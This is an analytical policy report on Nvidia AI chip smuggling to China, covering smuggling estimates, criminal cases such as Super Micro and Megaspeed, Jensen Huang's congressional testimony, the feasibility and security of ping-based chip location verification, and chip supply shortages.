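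The most detailed newer estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. Each B200 counts as more than two H100s in this total because it is more than twice as powerful.

| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
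| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 chips | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. The first starts with known cases of diverted or missing chips, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases, involving the server maker Super Micro and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90 percent of that total. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. Using the midpoints of these ranges lowers the total to about 190,000, and assuming that the reporting is about 80 percent accurate lowers it to about 150,000.

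Epoch AI then has to guess how much smuggling went undetected. If investigators and journalists found 25 percent of it, the real total is four times 150,000, or 600,000. If they found 10 percent, the total is 1.5 million, and if they found 80 percent, it is about 190,000. These rough figures are close to those from Epoch AI's full simulation, which has a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty in the total therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI based its guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

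The other method starts from the Chinese side. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers selling smuggled chips, which it estimates at 38 to 150 for 2024, by the number each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gives a median estimate of 700,000.

The agreement between the methods offers some reassurance, but less than it seems to, because the estimates share evidence. Epoch AI took most of its dealer numbers from CNAS, Zakaria also built on the CNAS estimate, and some of the same deals appear on both sides of Epoch AI's model. The low end of 290,000 is also somewhat doubtful. It is higher than the low end from either method alone because Epoch AI averaged the two sets of simulations, which narrowed the range.

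Even so, the low estimate would matter to China. Epoch AI's figures imply that China got about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories. If another 290,000 were smuggled in, they would make up about a fifth of its total, and 660,000 would make up about a third. But 660,000 is only about 3 percent of the world's stock, so a tracking system would mostly check chips held by honest owners.

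CSIS gives a larger number, citing unnamed analysts who think more than a million deliberately downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since October 2022. It does not explain how the number was estimated. Nvidia could legally sell some downgraded chips to China for much of that time, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

CNAS wanted chip designers to add location checks partly because the checks would produce real data on smuggling. This is a good reason to test the checks on a large sample of chips, but a weaker reason to require them on every chip, since a sample could be enough to estimate how many are smuggled.

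### What is proved and what is charged

In the clearest confirmed case, a plea deal involving a company called Hao Global covers 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China, according to Epoch AI. That is about 0.3 percent of Epoch AI's central estimate of the total smuggled.

The largest criminal case concerns Super Micro. On March 19, 2026, the Justice Department unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan Liaw, one of the company's founders, and two others connected to it, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) notes that the indictment does not name the company. Prosecutors allege that $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips went to a front company without room to store or use so many servers, and that most of the chips then went to China.

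The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth of servers reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI's list counts the full $2.5 billion worth, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If only the $510 million worth arrived, the total would be closer to 29,000 H100-equivalents.

| Case | Quantity | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Super Micro employees and associates | About 80,000 chips worth $2.5 billion | US indictment, unsealed March 2026 |
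| ALX Solutions, California | About 1,600 H100s | Two US arrests, August 2025 |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s, an older model | US arrests, November 2025 |
| Li Ming and Aperia, Singapore | About 15,600 H100s worth $390 million | Three people charged with fraud, 2025 |
| Singapore server purchases | 917 servers that may contain Nvidia chips | Charges, November 2026 |
| Megaspeed | Up to 50,000 chips unaccounted for | US criminal investigation |

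The quantities in the charged cases are mostly allegations too. Bloomberg Government's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025) reported that the two people arrested in the California case had allegedly exported tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips without licences. In the latest Singapore case, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* says only that the servers "may contain" Nvidia chips.

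Very little of this trade appears in public records. C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought in about six months, and 50 diverted shipments over three years, worth $13.4 million in all. That is about half a percent of the sum in the Super Micro indictment. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents explicitly mention, so it would miss any that competent smugglers kept out of the paperwork.

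### The Megaspeed affair

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). US officials suspect her of spying for China. She had a relationship with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, to whom she is not related. He says he never gave her sensitive information and did not believe she was a spy.

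Between its founding and November 2025, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia catalogued the company's servers, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 GPUs. Epoch AI, which quotes both figures from investigative reporting, treats the difference of 50,000 as the most that could have gone to China. Some of those chips could instead have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia had not catalogued.

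The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked for Nvidia's sales records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company the next month. Jensen Huang later told senators that Nvidia's inspectors had the impression Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". BIS officers made their own check on June 24, 2025, with Alice Huang present. Megaspeed says it cooperated with BIS and has hired a US law firm to review its compliance.

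Indonesian police searched the premises of Megaspeed's local subsidiary in early 2026 at the FBI's request. They found server racks that seemed never to have been unpacked, but no GPUs. An unnamed Indonesian official said that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it had then gone to China, possibly by private jet (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). The empty racks suggest that nobody installed the chips at the subsidiary, but they don't show where the chips went.

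In November 2026 the Malaysian trade ministry said it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate (The Star, *Miti says it has never cleared Megaspeed or subsidiary Speedmatrix*, 2026). Malaysian authorities were also investigating whether the affiliate had sent imported hardware on to other countries. On November 23 Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, citing a "significant risk" of diversion. Commerce did not state in the rule that any diversion had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026). US and Singaporean investigations were still continuing (Liang, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*, 2026).

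Five days later, Free Malaysia Today carried the most incriminating report so far, a Bloomberg story that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang. US rules bar Blackwell sales to China, so if the report is right, somebody probably smuggled those chips. But Huang's link to the data center does not by itself prove that the chips came from Megaspeed's inventory.

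### Huang's denials and his testimony

CyberScoop quoted Jensen Huang as saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* (2026) describes this as an assurance he had cultivated for years while building Nvidia's business in China.

He changed his position on December 1, 2026, in an 11-hour closed-door interview with two House committees. His prepared statement said that Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China, to the best of my knowledge". By the end of the day he had agreed under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). According to the Republican majority's summary, he did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia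 had sold to Megaspeed, or why it had stopped selling to the company.

On December 3, Jensen Huang admitted in public to the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a supply chain with many tiers (Cirrone, 2026, *Huang believes computers with Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China*). Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public. He replied that his earlier statements were not lies, because he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

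Huang had become more careful in his wording by the time of his written Senate testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), but he still did not concede that Megaspeed had done anything wrong. He says only that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips and that he wants to "get to the bottom of this".

After this admission, Nvidia can no longer oppose tracking on the ground that there is no smuggling to find. The admission is much weaker evidence of how many chips are smuggled, because Huang told the senators what he believed without giving a number, and Nvidia's inspectors can count only the equipment that customers let them inspect.

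### What a location check would have caught

Location checks would probably have helped most in the Super Micro case. If the chips in those servers had reported from China, or had failed to report from the country where the front company said they were, there would have been reason to investigate in the spring of 2025, almost a year before the indictment. CyberScoop mentions fake products among the smugglers' methods. A fake server might satisfy an inspector counting boxes, but it could not send a real chip's reply. The checks could still fail if Commerce left them to the server maker, because an employee who was in on the scheme could explain away the missing replies.

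In the Megaspeed case, location checks might have shown within weeks which of the 50,000 chips were running and where. They would have revealed less about chips that nobody had plugged in. CSIS notes that large data centers rarely run all their chips at once, so a chip that doesn't respond has not necessarily been diverted. But it would be very hard to explain for long why tens of thousands of expensive chips were not responding, and the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would eventually have required the exporter to report it.

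An earlier report may not have changed what the government did. Commerce had concerns about Megaspeed in 2024 but did not blacklist it until November 2026. Nvidia says it never received a formal warning, and cut Megaspeed off on its own. Location checks would give BIS better evidence but would not make it act faster.

The California case points to a gap in the Chip Security Act. The defendants allegedly used an American company to export chips without licences. The Act would not require a chip sold inside the United States to have a location mechanism until someone exports it, and a smuggler is unlikely to install one. Chipmakers could close this gap by putting the mechanism in every chip they sell, which might be simpler than making two versions. Older chips, such as the A100s in the Janford case, would need a software update, if they could support the checks.

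Location checks also can't detect remote use of chips abroad. Epoch AI leaves such use out of its estimate because US rules generally allowed it when the estimate was made. In his opening statement on December 3, Tim Scott complained about smuggling and, separately, about Chinese developers remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The 86,000 GPUs that Nvidia found at Megaspeed's sites would have passed a location check, no matter who was renting them.

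## Can a chip's location be verified without weakening the chip?

A server can work out roughly how far away a chip is by timing the chip's reply to a message. The method is cheap, and in November 2026 Nvidia began requiring some of its foreign customers to use a version of it. Critics of the Chip Security Act doubt that the method is reliable and fear that it would give hackers a new way into the chip. The fear of hacking is much better founded for a remote off switch, but both sides have often argued as if location checks and off switches were the same.

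### Timing a chip's reply

An advanced AI chip already contains a secret cryptographic key, which it can use to sign messages. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed a message. Cloud companies use this feature, called attestation, to check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its software. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* described how the same kind of key could help show where a chip is.

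1. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge and starts timing. The challenge is a fresh random number, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops timing and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied and not some other machine closer by.
4. From the delay, the landmark calculates the farthest away that the chip could be.

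The formula for the last step is short:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels out and back. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum.

Suppose a licensed chip should be in Singapore, and it answers a landmark there in 10 milliseconds. If the signal went through fiber, the chip can be no farther away than

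200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip isn't there. A reply from Shenzhen would have taken at least 26 milliseconds.

Radio and laser signals travel faster through air or space than light does through glass. A cautious regulator would therefore use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, which no signal can exceed:

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

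This still excludes Shenzhen by 1,100 km. Even on the cautious test, a landmark in Singapore could rule out Shenzhen if the reply took less than about 17 milliseconds.

The calculation gives only the chip's maximum distance from the landmark. A 10-millisecond reply doesn't reveal whether the chip is in Singapore, Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, because all three are within 1,000 km of the landmark. A maximum distance is often enough for the House committee's version of the Chip Security Act, under which the only question is whether someone has diverted a chip to a destination of concern. It would be less useful for the May 2025 text, under which the question was where the chip was.

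### Why delay works in only one direction

Congestion, a roundabout route or an owner who deliberately holds back the reply can all increase the measured time, which raises the calculated limit on the chip's distance. Nobody can remove the time the signal needs to cover the distance. Enough added delay could make a chip in Singapore look as if it might be in Shenzhen, but it can't make a chip in Shenzhen look as if it must be near Singapore. A badly slowed reply might leave the whole world as a possible location, which would itself be a reason to investigate, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out.

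An unsigned design note, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips* and informed by interviews with seven academics, uses this property to deal with congestion. Each landmark pings the chip about 20 times in a row and keeps only the fastest reply. Every disturbance adds time, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on the chip's distance. The note also recommends comparing results over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious.

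Only the simple distance limit has this protection. A system that tries to pinpoint a chip must combine estimates from several landmarks, and unusual traffic can make those estimates wrong because they depend on assumptions about how fast internet traffic normally moves. IAPS therefore treated pinpointing as a separate problem that nobody had solved for determined adversaries. It thought the narrower check, whether a chip is outside restricted countries, was probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

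### How near the landmark has to be

In an IAPS example that uses real ping times, a Japanese company installs a chip in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The round trip takes 9.33 milliseconds, so at fiber speed the chip can be no more than 933 km from Osaka, which rules out China. If the company resells the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the round trip rises to about 48 milliseconds and the maximum distance to 4,848 km. That range includes parts of China, so officials have a reason to ask questions.

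Shanghai is only about 1,370 km from Osaka. The limit is so much larger because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. In another of the paper's examples, a message from Moscow to New York traveled 11,050 km, though the cities are only about 7,500 km apart. The average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took slightly longer than the one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

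These detours help expose a chip that has moved to China, but they also make it harder for an honest owner to pass. The cautious test, which assumes signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, raises the limit for the Tokyo chip from 933 km to 1,400 km. That is just far enough to include Shanghai, so the test can't clear the chip even though it hasn't moved. Based on some experiments with real ping times, IAPS thought the cautious test might fail honest chips more than half the time. A regulator could accept the fiber limit, which a few very capable adversaries might beat, or put landmarks closer to the chips. If a landmark in Tokyo got a chip's reply in 2 milliseconds, the chip would be within 300 km of it even on the cautious test.

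The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a landmark on the Taiwanese shore would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to show that a chip is not on the mainland, assuming signals travel at fiber speed. That time would include computing the chip's signature, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. The design note recommends especially dense landmark coverage around Taiwan and near the border between the two Koreas.

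More landmarks cost more money, though not much by the standards of this industry. IAPS's 2024 paper estimated that several dozen would be enough and that the whole system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. A later IAPS estimate, quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, was 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) gives the same range, plus up to $1 million for writing the firmware. At $30,000 a chip, $12.5 million would buy about 400 chips. None of these estimates includes the cost of investigating chips that fail the location check.

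Published accuracy figures come mainly from tests on ordinary networked computers. The design note cites a European test that located machines to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and a US test that needed 450 landmarks for similar precision. The Foundation for American Innovation overstates the method's accuracy when it concludes from a median error of about 60 miles that the method is almost perfectly accurate at the level of countries. Half of all errors are larger than the median, and even a 60-mile error could place a chip in Malaysia when it is in Singapore, across a narrow strait. An error of several hundred miles would usually still be small enough to tell Malaysia from China.

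### GPS, audits and company statements

GPS is far more precise than timing pings, but its signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, and they are easy to fake. In 2013, researchers at the University of Texas used false GPS signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. The design note suggests stronger versions of GPS as a supplement for data centers near borders, where the owner could install an antenna.

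| Method | Cost | Precision | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ping-based verification | Low per chip once the landmarks exist | Tens to hundreds of kilometers | Good for excluding distant countries, if the chip is on and connected |
| GPS | Low, but needs an antenna | About 3 to 100 meters | Poor indoors and against anyone willing to fake a signal |
| On-site audit | High, mostly staff and travel | The exact rack | Good on the day, if inspectors test the equipment; none between visits |
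| Company attestation | Very low | As exact as the company's records | Depends on the company's honesty |

A company attestation is a formal statement that the chips are where they should be. It is useful when the company has a lot to lose by lying, such as a large American cloud provider that would risk its reputation and future licences. A shell company that plans to disappear after one shipment risks very little. Avellar and Grunewald rate a related method, tracing chips through shipping documents, as low in effectiveness because smugglers can forge documents and hide who owns a company.

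Avellar and Grunewald rate both on-site inspections and ping-based verification as highly effective, based on their own judgment rather than a trial. The Super Micro case shows how much an inspection depends on the inspector. According to the indictment, the defendants prepared for an inspection by setting up replica servers that did not work, and one of them posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm the identity of the people they meet and test whether the equipment runs. A stronger inspection would also have a sample of the chips sign a challenge on the spot, as in the first half of a ping check.

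Inspectors also need to know how many chips should currently be in a given building. BIS's records don't show this, though they do show how many chips a company has shipped to a buyer over time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could require inventory records from more buyers, as it already does from certain approved foreign data centers. Even good records may not be enough. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international nuclear inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the facilities they had been told about and missed a secret weapons program elsewhere.

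Under a less familiar proposal, BIS would choose a chip's serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or trade office. An owner whose chips were in China would struggle to meet the deadline. The request would not disrupt an honest data center much, because operators already replace broken chips. In one fleet of 1,056 GPUs that Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 0.45 percent needed physical replacement each year. But embassy staff would need secure storage and training to recognize a fake, and BIS would first need a register of who owns each chip.

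Avellar and Grunewald would combine the methods, using pings to check chips continuously and following up with a video inspection or a visit when something looks wrong. This makes good use of a small agency, though the House committee's bill would not require Commerce to combine them.

### What a ping can't establish

A valid reply shows that whoever answered had the chip's key, so the check is only as secure as that key. James Petrie, a compute security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, told AI Frontiers that Nvidia's documents place the key inside the chip, where it is very hard to reach. Someone with the chip, money and specialized tools might still be able to extract the key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by tiny differences in its hardware instead of by a stored key. They re-identified up to 100 percent of the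 GPUs in small-scale tests, which is encouraging but far from proof that the method would work for a million chips.

A chip must also have power and a network connection to reply to a location check. It can't reply from a crate or a warehouse, which is often where it is when smugglers move it. A landmark may detect only that a chip has failed to appear at its destination, or that it has stopped replying after months of normal service. The design note therefore proposes requiring owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of use, so that officials could tell which chips had a known reason for not replying. Isolated data centers would still need another method.

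The landmarks must also be trustworthy, since someone who controlled one could corrupt its measurements. Designers can limit the damage by using many landmarks run by different providers and choosing methods that tolerate a few bad readings. IAPS concluded that a good system would raise the cost of running an illicit data center and sometimes catch one, though it would not stop every well-resourced state. It compared an imperfect location check to an email spam filter, which people find useful even though some spam gets through.

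### From one prototype to Nvidia's customers

The trial supporters cite most often ran on Nvidia's H100. A small team of software engineers built the prototype in a few weeks from readily available software, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, and Transformer reports that it used Google's cloud servers as landmarks. The trial showed that the method could run without new hardware on a chip Nvidia had already sold. It could not show how often chips in permitted locations would fail the check across hundreds of data centers, which is the main thing the trade associations wanted tested.

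Estimates of how long a full system would take vary widely. IAPS has suggested as little as six months, and Avellar and Grunewald say ping-based verification is possible within about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates ping-based verification as highly feasible but two to four years away. The Chip Security Act's original 180-day deadline depended on the most optimistic estimate.

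In December 2025, Nvidia announced its own monitoring software, later named Fleet Intelligence, in *Opt-In NVIDIA Software Enables Data Center Fleet Management*. Customers can choose to install a small program on their servers. It sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors to an Nvidia website, but can't change how a GPU works. The announcement presented the software as a way to keep data centers running well and did not mention smuggling. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling. TechSpot noted that smugglers were unlikely to opt in.

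Nvidia explained the identity check in more detail when it made the tool generally available in May 2026. Each GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the measurements with a certificate stored on the device. An Nvidia service then compares them with expected values, daily or when the customer asks. But Nvidia offers this check only for its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The tool can monitor older Hopper chips, such as the H100 and H200, but can't confirm their identity this way. This gap matters because several of the known smuggling cases involve H100s. Software may be able to close it, since the independent prototype ran on an H100.

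In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud providers in the region had to join Nvidia's monitoring program to qualify as official partners. On November 30, as Jensen Huang prepared to testify about smuggling, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool estimates a chip's location from communication delays and other technical readings, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) adds that the results are meant for use in BIS audits. Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites.

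This is strong evidence that location checks are feasible, because Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, would hardly impose an unworkable tool on its own customers. It is weaker evidence that the tool catches smugglers, because Nvidia's May description doesn't include the tool's location accuracy or false alarm rate.

Coverage was also still small. Fleet Intelligence monitored more than 100,000 GPUs at the end of November, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Megaspeed alone had imported at least 136,000. The monitored chips were probably about 1 percent of the world's stock, judging by Epoch AI's estimate of that stock. The new requirement would cover a company like Megaspeed, which rents out computing power, but perhaps not a front company that buys servers and claims to use them itself. Nvidia can also relax the requirement,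 since it is a condition of doing business with Nvidia, and it doesn't bind rival chipmakers. A statute would fix both problems.

One reseller's reaction supports the sponsors' argument that tracking could help trade. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American company with a regional hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his honest customers had to go through another layer of compliance, but that he would promise to install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval for GPUs.

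Jensen Huang now says, in his Senate testimony, that Nvidia developed and deployed the tool to help detect and prevent smuggling, but that no company can stop smuggling alone.

### Foster's account

Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia knew all along that tracking was possible. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that when he discussed the Chip Security Act's technical requirements with company representatives, they said "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Foster didn't ask why Nvidia wasn't already tracking its chips voluntarily. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

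Foster is one of the bill's original cosponsors, so he has an interest in telling the story this way, but his account fits the public record. AI Frontiers reported in May 2025 that Nvidia had acknowledged it was technically feasible to develop a system that sent "limited telemetry", including a chip's location. Less than three weeks after Foster's interview, the company made such a system compulsory for some customers. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, had called the mandates "potentially infeasible" in March. The association might have meant a system that worked for every chip and every manufacturer, which is harder than what Foster's contacts seem to have had in mind. Its objection no longer holds if it meant that no check would work on Nvidia's newest chips.

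### The fear of a backdoor

In the summer of 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its H20 chips. The Chip Security Act appears to have fueled their concern, according to Transformer. They later warned the company against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", Vietnam Star reported. A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal security.

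Nvidia replied that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It argued that either one would give hackers a way in, and that there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor. This reply did not fit the Chip Security Act, because a ping check needs neither feature. It made more sense as a message to Chinese customers, because Nvidia had to persuade them that Washington could not access or disable chips they had already bought.

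A location check on an H20 would only have confirmed that the chip was in China, where Nvidia had legally sold it. Chinese buyers had much more to fear from a kill switch, which could have disabled their chips in a future trade dispute.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American critic, warned that a location feature would create a new target for hackers. Hackers who found a flaw in it might locate chips in military or government systems, or gain access to the chips themselves. Old chips might keep the flaw for years after newer models had fixed it. The group also feared that the bill's study of further mechanisms would lead to a kill switch, which could endanger lives if hackers or officials used it on chips that supported a hospital.

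The center compared the bill to the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with a built-in way for the government to read messages. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access, and the project failed. The center wrongly says the flaw allowed unauthorized access through the backdoor. The case is better evidence that people will evade a mandated feature than that outsiders will break in through it, although many experts at the time also feared a break-in.

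The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a ping check would not be secret and could not control the chip. The owner would run openly available software over channels that Nvidia already uses for attestation. The software could not read the customer's data or slow the chip, and it would reveal only an approximate location. The fund adds that companies like Nvidia already collect more sensitive information from customers, such as power use, which might reveal when an AI company is training a model. It quotes Nvidia's view that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors".

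This answers the charge of a backdoor well, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of new vulnerabilities. The fund says the check would introduce no new hardware vulnerabilities, but software that answers messages from the internet can have flaws too. The harm a flaw could do would depend on the design. If the check can only sign a number, someone who breaks it may learn little more than where the chip is, but the consequences could be much worse if the same software can also change the chip's settings. Engineers can reduce the danger, though not eliminate it, by keeping the check separate from everything else and by publishing the code, as Nvidia has done for the program that customers install.

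### Reading a location and disabling a chip

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's point about secrecy applies fully to reading a chip's location. A list of which companies own which chips, and where, would interest foreign spies even if it located each chip only to within 50 miles. Sensitive sites in the United States could leave the feature off, since the bill covers only exports, and sensitive sites abroad could rely on inspections.

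The center also warned that security mechanisms would need extra components and power and might slow chips down. That could be true of features built into the hardware, but it hardly applies to a ping. If ten landmarks each sent 20 pings with a 10-millisecond round trip, one after another, the check would take two seconds. In the design note's plan, the server's ordinary processor handles most of the exchange, and the AI chip only signs the messages.

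Unreliability is a much more serious objection to disabling a chip than to locating it. The center is right that delay-based methods are often imprecise, and IAPS's cautious test might fail more than half of the chips that are where their owners say they are. If a failed check only prompts a question from the exporter, the owner can explain that a cable was cut or that the server was down for repairs. But if it shuts off the chip, the same error stops a company's work, and a cable failure that cut off a whole region could stop thousands of chips at once. An attacker who could block or corrupt the checks could cause such a shutdown deliberately.

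The House committee's text does not require a kill switch. Nvidia still had some reason to worry that location checks would lead to one, because several proponents of the checks had openly discussed that step. IAPS's 2024 paper described "region locking", which would disable or limit a chip whose location nobody could confirm. The unsigned design note favors slowing or deactivating chips that fail location checks, though only after thorough testing. AI Frontiers suggested that automatic geofencing could help an underfunded BIS.

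Foster's plans go in the same direction. He told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and someone would have to verify the licence before the chip could connect. Depending on the details, a chip without a valid licence might be useless for large AI projects. Nvidia's warning about kill switches would be a serious objection to that bill, but it is a weak objection to requiring a chip to sign a number and send it back.

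## Would priority for American buyers have helped them, or Huawei?

Supporters of the GAIN AI Act said that Nvidia's sales to China left Americans short of chips. Opponents said that Chinese customers who couldn't buy from Nvidia would fund Huawei's growth. The supporters' claim was doubtful when Banks and Warren proposed the act in September 2025, but became much stronger within a few months. The opponents' claim is weak in the short run, mainly because Huawei can't make enough chips to replace Nvidia's.

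### Were chips sold out in 2025?

In August 2025, Jensen Huang told investors that "everything" was sold out and that AI startups were "scrambling to get capacity", Transformer reported. Nvidia corrected this on September 2 in a post on X, which TipRanks reproduced. The post said that Nvidia's cloud partners could rent out every H100 and H200 they had online, but that Nvidia had "more than enough" of both to fill every order without delay.

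Both statements can be true. Most startups rent their GPUs, and a cloud company with none free has to turn them away. It can order more from Nvidia, but it also needs a building, electricity and time to install them. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, argued that waits of several months might be normal for advanced GPUs. Still, Nvidia promised prompt delivery only of the H100 and H200, while Carson and Cass had complained mostly about Blackwell chips.

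Later evidence partly supports Nvidia's account of mid-2025. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), the most common limit on AI companies' growth in 2024 and 2025 was power for their data centers. Faster chip delivery would not have helped a company that was waiting for a grid connection. In early 2025 TSMC was using only about 70 percent of its capacity for 3-nanometer chips, its most advanced process for AI at the time.

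The White House's forecast was much less accurate. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios expected enough chips for a couple of years. By November TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said demand for advanced chips was about three times what the company could make. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines have run near or above full capacity since late 2025. Sam Altman of OpenAI also said in November that a lack of computing power was forcing his company to hold back new features.

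Rental prices also point to a shortage in 2026. A chip normally gets cheaper to rent as newer ones replace it, but that spring the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *The Great GPU Shortage* that H100 rents had risen 40 percent. By early September an H100 cost $3.28 an hour, up from $2.69 a month earlier, according to *Even Nvidia's Older H100 Becomes Scarce* (2026), from the Korean news site iNews24. Companies that couldn't get enough of the newest chips were apparently renting older ones.

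The shortage may already be easing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A few weeks of falling rental rates don't prove that the shortage is over, especially since the H100's rental price had moved between about $2.50 and more than $3 within a single month. But permanent priority rules would also have to work when chips are plentiful.

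### Wafers, memory and packaging

An AI chip has two main components, a processor and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). TSMC prints the processor, or logic die, on a silicon wafer. A memory company makes the HBM by stacking memory dies so that data can move in and out very quickly. Packaging then joins the two. A shortage at any of these steps limits the number of finished chips.

| Input | Main makers | Supply in 2026 |
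|---|---|---|
| Advanced logic wafers | TSMC | Very tight; TSMC expects supply to meet demand in 2027 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Very tight; SK Hynix's chief executive says the shortage could last until 2030 |
| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC | Tight but easing |

Carson and Cass emphasized packaging, which was the main bottleneck in 2023. CNAS found that by 2026 wafers and memory were scarcer than packaging. Their broader point still holds, because chips made for China also use wafers and memory.

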